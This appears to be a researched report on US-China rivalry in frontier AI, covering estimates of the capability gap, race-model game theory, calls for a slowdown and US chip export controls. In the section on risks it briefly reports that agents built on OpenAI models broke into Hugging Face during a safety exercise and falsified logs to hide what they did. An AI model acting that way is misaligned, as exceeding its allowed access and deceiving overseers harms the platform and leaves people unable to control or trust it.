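# China, the West and the governance of advanced AI: competition, dialogue and joint safety work

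## The two AI powers and the institutions that speak for them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, so a rule for the most dangerous models would do little good unless it applied in both countries. But the two governments compete in trade, military power and AI. After a summit in late September 2026, they agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warnings about dangerous incidents, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Official American texts use the term "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

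### The companies and what they have to work with

The leading American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, are also near the top. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen), according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

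American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can only use them through the developer's own service. Chinese companies more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But OpenAI published an open-weight model in August 2025, and Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max only as a service. The difference matters for safety because a developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw a closed model but can do none of this once the weights are public.

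Much of the American lead comes from compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. This power comes from specialised chips, and the US government restricts sales of the best ones to China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 with about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵. Its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, is about 9.7 × 10²⁴, roughly a seventh of the GPT-5 figure. Epoch labels both American estimates speculative, so the ratio is rough.

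One reason Chinese developers stay close with far fewer resources is that they arrive later and can use methods that others paid to discover. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It adds that state policy and capital support the spread of the results. However, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has since joined OpenAI, called Kimi a genuinely capable model, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026). The committee and Ball could both be partly right.

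Money is less of a constraint than it was. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at about $65 billion by mid-July 2026, roughly ten times its value when it listed in Hong Kong that January. These figures come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models.

### How far apart the best models are

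Most estimates from 2026 put the leading Chinese or open-weight models four to nine months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI found that since 2023 every model at the frontier had been American, and Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Epoch's most cited recent figure, from 29 May 2026, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the latest earlier date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled the benchmark results and refitted the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at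 least 5% of the resamples. This lenient test gives an average lag of four months. The lag is six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it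 has fewer tests of that kind.

CAISI uses a method from exam statistics, with models in place of pupils and tasks in place of questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 16 benchmarks in five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and on 1 May 2026 placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. The best American model in that evaluation, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 to DeepSeek's 800, on a scale where 200 points means three times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten.

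In July CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December, and similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI and the UK AISI published a later, more limited test, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. It does not estimate the lag in months. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the strongest American models ran code of their own choosing on the target in about 20, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

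The most recent estimate in months appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in an entry of 16 October 2026 on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Source | What it compares | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | Five domains, some tests not public | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, any country | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
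| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier US models | General; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, August 2026 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | Cyber only, preliminary | None given |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

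### Why one figure cannot stand in for another

It is tempting to read all of these as "how far behind China is". Some of them measure something else.

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, even though the best open models are now mostly Chinese. Epoch estimated that open models trailed closed ones by three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months over nearly the same period. The open group included American models such as Meta's Llama, which presumably explains part of the difference.

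Results also depend on what is tested. AISI warns against inferring other capabilities from its cyber results. A model can nearly match another in one field and be far behind it in a different one. In CAISI's May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

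Developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, and DeepSeek's self-reported results implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI found eight. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, and used private benchmarks to estimate the gap at 8 to 10 months. Private tests may be biased against Chinese models, though, because testers often run these models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is.

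Measuring the lag in months can also mislead. It shows how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, but not how far the frontier has moved since. GLM-5.2 matched a February model on cyber tasks, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. On the Chrome exploit benchmark, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 and Mythos Preview 57. So although it is fair to call GLM-5.2 four months behind Mythos Preview, readers could wrongly take that to mean it is nearly as good.

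It is reasonable to suspect CAISI of political bias, but the evidence for actual bias looks thin. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and when NIST announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". In May 2026 The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the index of the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a steady one. However, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and AISI, using its own tasks, matched GLM-5.2 to the same Claude model on cyber as CAISI had. In July CAISI also found a gap of about six months for GLM-5.2, which fits poorly with steady widening.

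Popular rankings change faster than any of these estimates. Kimi K3 topped the Arena coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July and stood third on the Artificial Analysis index, but by mid-September it was ninth. Ahmed (2026) reported on 27 November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, and warned that the lag could reach nine months.

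For governance, the rough size of the gap between American and Chinese models matters more than the exact figure. A rule that bound only American developers would cover today's most capable models, but within about a year it would probably miss Chinese models that had become just as capable.

### Who decides and who speaks

In China the Communist Party leadership sets the direction, and Xi Jinping presents it himself. He said at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces the rules for AI services that the public uses. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research programmes and research ethics. The Foreign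 Ministry argues China's case at the United Nations and in diplomatic talks. He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of economic relations with Washington, now has AI as well as trade on his agenda. China's counterpart to CAISI for testing and safety research is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions.

In the United States, the White House makes the decisions on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and in the same speech promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Treasury currently leads the American side of the dialogue with China. The Commerce Department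 administers the chip rules and houses CAISI, which tests Chinese models, so the testing and the talks are run by different departments. Congress expresses its own views through committee reports and legislation.

Britain's main contribution is AISI, whose test results both American officials and the press rely on. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

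Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks, such as the dialogue agreed in 2026, involve only officials. Track 1.5 talks bring officials together with private experts. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, such as academics and retired officials, who can speak more freely because they cannot commit a government to anything.

### The risks on both sides' minds

Four dangers recur in these talks, and cyberattack is the most immediate. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai had anticipated some of this and held back the model's weights for safety testing because the model was skilled at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

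Biological misuse means using a model to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions at a much higher rate than the American models it tested. It measured compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct.

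Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The closest thing to a real example happened in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. People regained control, so it was at most a partial case.

Military escalation is the least tested of the four, and the examples are still hypothetical. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could be accidents in AI research or deliberate attacks. If one affected a country's nuclear command-and-control systems, she said, the leaders of both countries should hear about it quickly. The government whose systems were affected might have very little time to work out whether it was an accident or an attack.

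## How rivalry changes the incentive to be careful

A developer of frontier AI has reason to be careful, since a model that goes badly wrong harms its maker along with everyone else. Competition also gives the developer a reason to hurry, because a rival can catch up while it tests carefully. Researchers have modelled this competitive pressure mathematically for more than a decade. Their results lend support both to people who want a larger American lead over China and to people who want less hostility between the two countries.

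### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

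A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also the follower's expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s − Δ = s(1 − e), or s = Δ/e. If the leader were more careful than that, the follower would gain by undercutting it. If the leader were less careful, it would take extra risk for no benefit, because it would win anyway. So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or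 total safety if Δ is larger than e.

| Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

These percentages only illustrate the mechanism. The model measures the lead in units of safety, not months, so estimates of how far Chinese AI systems lag can't serve as inputs.

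Doubling the lead makes the leader as careful as halving the enmity would, because only the ratio of the two matters. Supporters of export controls, which are meant to preserve the American lead, can therefore cite the same formula as supporters of diplomacy. But one policy can change both. If chip controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

The number of competitors also affects the incentive to be careful. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that enmity is 1. Two teams would then take full precautions, but with five teams the chance of disaster is 60%. Counting only countries may understate the number of competitors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that only a few months usually separate the top American developers, and that their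 lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If so, much of the pressure on an American company to hurry may come from other American companies.

### What happens when the assumptions change

In the model, the first working AI decides the whole outcome. Jeffrey Ding doubts this in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from his newsletter ChinAI. He points to electricity, which changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons. He allows that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. If they're right, losing is less bad than in the model's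 worst case, and e is lower.

A second simplification is that the team with the higher score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20. In this model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety brings a large gain in the chance of winning.

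Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 2, and an enmity of 1 (each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster), their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

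Emery-Xu and colleagues found that information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. States may learn that they are close and cut safety drastically, or learn that they are far apart and compete less hard. Except in highly decisive races, the race is safer when both sides can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The paper's example is the atomic bomb. The United States pressed ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities also make a slower pace harder to sustain, according to the literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). I expect published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models to reduce the danger, unless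 both governments come to believe that a tiny lead decides everything.

The model also assumes that any added safety slows development, which is too strong. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one reader pointed out that a system may need some safety to work at all. Lost speed also matters less to a country with a comfortable lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the United States has ten times China's compute and treats this as a lead of one to two years. But tests of models in 2026 mostly put China four to nine months behind, so compute alone probably overstates how much room the United States has for caution.

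### When a disaster is worse than losing

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this limit in their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and losing control of the AI gives both states a payoff of −C, where C can be more than 1. Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of researchers.

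Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and the outcome depends little on luck. Under the preprint's formulas, a joint pause is then stable if C exceeds about 1.6, but a state would pause while its rival raced only if C exceeded about 8.9. Between those values, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. The preprint calls this situation Trust, because the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. If C is below this range, both race (Preemption), and if it is above, both pause (Safe Harmony). If the loser instead keeps 30% of the prize, a joint pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8.

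A lead makes this harder. With a lead of 0.2, the leader prefers to pause once C passes about 1.4, whatever its rival does, but the follower keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. The follower has a reason to gamble because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The paper calls this Subversion. A lead of 0.5 would cut the follower's chance to 3%, so a very large lead still protects the leader.

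Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is limited evidence of how governments behave, but a formal model by Stafford and colleagues gives a related result. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a larger gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. If that is right, a policy of extending the American lead works best when relations with China are good.

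### Whether China is racing

All of these models assume that both sides want to reach the same goal first. It is not obvious that China does.

The Chinese government's plans focus mainly on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for the spread of AI agents and smart devices. In September 2026 Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Bloomberg, described Beijing's support for AI as a way to raise industrial productivity. A government with that aim needs good, cheap models and many users much more than it needs to build the first superintelligence.

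Chinese companies have bigger ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, an example that Roussel and his co-authors take from the American Enterprise Institute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said his company's goal is general AI. A company's roadmap is not state policy, and executives have commercial reasons to sound ambitious. But China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also described AI in a September article as a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*.

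The evidence fits the view that the Chinese government cares most about applications, while Chinese companies also want general AI. This is a weaker claim than that Beijing is running a state race to superintelligence. It is still not very reassuring, because a company that builds better models for factories and offices may also be getting closer to general AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race could create the race it describes. If Washington speeds up and restricts China because it believes China is racing, Beijing has more reason to race, and its response then seems to confirm Washington's belief. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also count the effect on opponents as a drawback of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing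 would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

But rhetoric can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said both sides would rationally keep pushing because AI has so much economic and military value. Calmer language would not remove that incentive, but it might lower enmity, which in the race model helps even if both sides continue to compete.

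### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that rivals will not trust each other. It argues that a state which sees a rival close to AI dominance would have good reason to sabotage the project, because the rival might succeed and become unbeatable, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Sabotage could range from covert interference with training to cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, physical strikes on data centres. If both states expect this response, neither gains much by rushing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

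In the race model's terms, the threat of sabotage makes cutting corners less useful, because a team that pulls ahead may be stopped before it finishes. Roussel et al. cite the sabotage proposal among the mechanisms that could lead both states towards a joint pause.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a state may not know when a rival's AI project has become dangerous enough to attack. The forecaster Peter Wildeford raised this problem in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A government could strike too late, or strike a harmless project and start a conflict.

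Sabotage may also only delay a rival's AI project. The rival could rebuild at hidden or better-protected sites, and the attacker would then know less about its progress. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a state to attack first, possibly on uncertain intelligence. So the proposal is more convincing as a description of how an AI race could turn violent than as a plan for keeping it stable.

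### The calls to slow down in 2026

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the July attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that strayed as far from its makers' intentions could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

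Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. According to The New Indian Express, he described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

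Amodei wanted the United States to keep its lead. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). He also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Anthropic had taken a similar position in May, when its *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

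Trump rejected the idea within days. The New Indian Express reported that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Both men were describing a winner-takes-all race, the kind that leads to the least caution in the models.

China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September. "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," it said, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. It called for "open and inclusive" development. The state-backed newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Neither reply addressed whether a slower pace would be safer. That is perhaps unsurprising, since Amodei's essay asked for both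 cooperation and tighter chip controls.

The New Indian Express column describes his plan as a case of Subversion, in which the leader slows down, expects the follower to keep racing and tries to block it with export controls. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, the follower becomes more willing to pause when it sees losing control as more dangerous, not when the gap widens. On that view, persuading Beijing that the danger is real would do more to bring about a joint slowdown than further chip controls. Supporters of the controls can answer that persuasion may fail, and that a large lead at least gives American developers time to be careful.

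On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and again called for both talks with China and export controls. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Freedom Bunker reported that the company had also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and that Amodei wanted a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

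If American developers are six to 12 months ahead, a six-week delay across all of them would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, assuming Chinese developers kept their pace. But *America First*, a newsletter essay, points out that if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, slowing the American ones could slow the Chinese ones too. The delay would then shorten the lead by less.

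## Chip export controls and their effect on cooperation

Chip export controls are the US government's main tool for keeping its lead in AI. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the chips that train and run the best models, and of the machines that make those chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, says they limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Beijing says they hold back its economy. This disagreement comes up in the AI talks because the American department that leads those talks also wrote the newest controls.

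### How the controls work

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips to control mainly by speed. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the BIS rule of October 2023, requires a licence to sell China a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers some slower chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, because otherwise a buyer could replace one big chip with several small ones.

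A licence permits a particular sale, and the policy for granting licences matters as much as the threshold for requiring one. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS refuses nearly every application, while under case-by-case review it may approve a sale with conditions. BIS also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's best chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

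Companies on the Entity List need a licence to buy American goods that others can buy freely. A listed company could get around this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. After trade talks with China, BIS suspended this rule until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

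Limits on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making its own substitutes for restricted chips. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added machines used to make certain chips below 16 nanometres to its controls, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, extended the controls to more foreign-made equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

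### From the 2022 ban to licensed H200 sales

The October 2022 rules restricted chips based on both their speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the connection-speed criterion, which brought both chips under the controls. Mondaq reported that BIS also expanded licence requirements to 43 countries to catch resale. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400.

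The US reversed its chip export policy several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that exempted 18 allies and partners, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes. In April the Trump administration required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in effect stopped sales, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It reversed the H20 decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese officials were urging companies not to buy the chip.

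In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which his administration had blocked eight months earlier. BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, buyers needed screening procedures, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government took a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

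### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could often rent them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China illegally.

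On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule against both practices, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS adds up the power across linked data centres that share work as one system. The National Law Review converted the limit into hardware:

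| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

By the standards of frontier AI, 758 H100s is a small number. Running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for training, they would need about a year to do the training computation that Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about seven years to do that of GPT-5. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips to do research or run a modest service, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

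Enforcement depends on chip sellers finding out who their customers' customers are. A seller must obtain the data centre's customer checks, including who owns each customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence for the change, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

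The rule has some large gaps. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content but do not generate anything. According to the National Law Review, it also leaves out data centres inside the United States. On that reading, the rule would stop a Chinese company from renting a large cluster in Malaysia but not in Texas.

To make smuggling harder, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS monthly. It also tightens a January 2025 rule on foreign chip factories, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), to make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. The tightening could also hurt friendly countries.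 In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel that lack prior approval.

The legal basis for BIS's interim final rule on remote access to AI chips is uncertain. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS is taking comments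 until 19 January 2027.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale took the announcement's unusual wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

### What the controls have done to Chinese computing power

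Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold in China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier, according to Sen in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly spent over $35 billion on orders for more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weaker but meet the export rules.

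Chinese developers have described a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put far more into research.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Sen also gives a Chinese price of more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. US controls restrict their sale to China, so some presumably arrive illegally. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that smuggled chips would provide 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and rented foreign data centres nearly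 a third. If that is about right, closing the rental route would matter more than four times as much as stopping smugglers, though the effect depends on enforcement.

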